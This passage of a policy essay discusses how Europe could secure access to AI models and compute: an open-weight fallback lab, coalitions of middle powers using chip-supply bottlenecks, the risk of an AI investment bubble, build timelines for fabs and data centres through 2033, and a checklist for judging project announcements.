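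Europe therefore needs at least one lab that can keep producing decent open models if China stops. Such a lab could stay some way behind the frontier, which costs far less than leading. Z.ai built a better model than Large 4 after raising about $0.6 billion in its stock market listing. Supporting a European lab of this kind for several years would probably take a few billion euros, a small fraction of the cost of a full-scale lab.

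### Bottlenecks and partners

More money for ASML's suppliers, imec, chip design and packaging would protect industries that Europe already leads and fill gaps that have stopped its car factories, but it would do little in a sudden cut-off. The way an embargo would probably unfold suggests that ASML gives the Netherlands some leverage over a year or two, but almost none over a week.

A coalition could apply more pressure. *The Future's Not Set* proposes that middle powers pool their control over supply bottlenecks, such as Dutch EUV machines, Japanese photoresist and Korean high-bandwidth memory, and negotiate together for access to frontier models. If the talks failed, the members would have lost far less than $500 billion and could still use the alliance for a joint lab.

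Forethought, a research organisation, recommends that such countries insist on the same commercial terms as American companies. This demand is clear and easier to check than a general promise of friendship. It would not help if a lab kept its best model for internal use, because American customers would not have access either.

The coalition's main weakness is that each member could do better by leaving. Chatham House describes the alternative, in which a country commits fully to the American or Chinese system in return for guaranteed access and lower costs. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China under such an arrangement. Japan and South Korea also rely on American troops, and Washington could offer either of them a good deal because the coalition needed that country.

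Pooling computing and research is less fragile, since a member that leaves takes only its own share. The Tony Blair Institute wants the EU to work with the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, and to act through groups of willing countries where the whole bloc is too slow. Britain could contribute experienced researchers and its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. But Britain's public computing is modest. Its main AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 MW. Canada is already involved through Cohere's agreement to take over Aleph Alpha.

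A joint lab would split the cost but add disputes about where to put it. Airbus took decades to become a strong rival to Boeing, and aircraft change far more slowly than AI models. Partners should therefore give one company clear control and buy its services jointly, instead of dividing the work by country.

### If AI investment is a bubble

If AI investment is a bubble, Europe could save a great deal by waiting. Private AI investment in the United States reached $286 billion in 2025. Woodward and Rogoyski call the frontier labs commercially fragile because their borrowing far exceeds their earnings. A loss of confidence could force labs to merge or close, and accelerators might then sell for a fraction of their price, as fibre-optic networks did after the telecoms crash of 2001.

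Followers also save money without a crash. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that better methods halve the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. Over three years:

2^(36 ÷ 8) ≈ 23

A model that needs $70 million of computing today would need about $3 million in three years, before counting better chips.

But the later buyer gets today's model after everyone else has moved on to newer ones. The bubble also may not burst soon. Anthropic's recent operating profit shows that some of the demand is real, although the company must grow much more to meet its computing commitments. A crash could cut Europeans off from the models they use as abruptly as a government order, which is a reason to have a fallback whether or not the investment is excessive.

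The sensible response depends on the asset. Accelerators lose value quickly, so Europe should buy only as many as it has customers for. A high-voltage line takes four to eight years to build but lasts for decades, and factories and households can use it if AI companies don't. Preparing the grid early and buying chips late would therefore keep most of the benefit of waiting. A full-scale frontier lab could not follow this plan because it has to reserve chips well in advance, so the bubble argument is strongest against building one.

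### From January 2027 to the end of 2033

The table assumes that governments decide in January 2027 and that no step goes badly wrong.

| By the end of | Could be working | Still unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | open models on European hardware; joint access terms; a Mistral model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; first-phase gigafactories; sites of 100–300 MW with an existing grid connection | almost any gigawatt campus; new packaging plants |
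| 2030 | gigawatt campuses at old power-station sites; full-size gigafactories, if the next EU budget pays for them; a packaging plant; new European chip designs made by TSMC | much of the extra compute in Europe 2031's hopeful branch; most new high-voltage lines |
| 2033 | campuses that needed new lines, where permits went well; a leading-edge fab run by an experienced company, in its first year or so of volume production | a European-owned leading-edge process with competitive yields; new large reactors |

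The fab would need 10–18 months for permits, 34 months for construction and 22–24 months for installing and qualifying the machines, as at TSMC's first Arizona fab. That adds up to 66–76 months, so volume production would start between mid-2032 and spring 2033, or later if the EU had to spend a year or two finding an operator and customers. The Commission hopes to start pilot production at its planned leading-edge plant between 2030 and 2033, but only the second half of that range looks realistic.

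Running steps side by side makes the largest difference for data centres. Take a gigawatt campus on an old power-station site that needs no new line. Suppose the network study takes a year, permits two years, transformers two and a half, construction one and a half, and accelerators one. If a cautious public agency finished each step before starting the next:

1 + 2 + 2.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 8 years, or January 2035

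If it ordered transformers and began the study at the same time as it applied for permits, then ordered accelerators during construction:

2 + 1.5 = 3.5 years, or mid-2030

The faster schedule risks tens of millions of dollars on transformers that might have to be resold, but the slower one would take more than four years longer.

Some of this work can happen in parallel. A lab can hire researchers and run experiments on rented accelerators before its own site has power. Governments can negotiate access while engineers set up the fallback, and chip designers can start work long before a packaging plant opens. Other steps must happen in order. Engineers cannot design a grid upgrade until they have studied what is needed, and a fab's staff cannot learn from production until its machines are running.

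In January 2027, governments should pay for the open-weight fallback, begin joint talks on access, and secure sites, grid studies and transformers. They should also support a European lab that can follow the frontier, and review its results at the end of 2028. A new leading-edge fab should wait until an experienced company agrees to run it and customers sign contracts for its output. Leicht told High Variance that there may be only a few years left to act. The cheap steps could all be under way within months, whereas a new fab could not help before 2032, so that warning is a poor reason to rush into building one.

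### Checking an announcement

The answers to five questions show whether a project is likely to open or is still only a plan. The questions are listed roughly in order of how long a missing answer can delay the project.

1. Is there a signed power connection? It should name the substation, the number of megawatts and the date. A letter saying that the grid operator is studying the request doesn't count.
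2. Has anyone ordered the chips? Look for a delivery date and a deposit. For a fab, ask the same about its lithography machines.
3. How much money is committed? Leave out sums that depend on a future budget, and loans that depend on customers nobody has found.
4. Who are the customers? They should have names and contracts that last several years. Intel's cancelled site in Magdeburg had a large subsidy on offer but lacked these.
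5. Have the staff done this before? A lab needs people who have trained large models, and a fab needs a team that has raised yields in volume production.

Mistral's site south of Paris does well on funding, customers and staff. The gigafactory programme does less well so far. It has only letters of intent for chips, most of the EU's money must wait for a future budget, and about two-thirds of the capacity still needs private customers.
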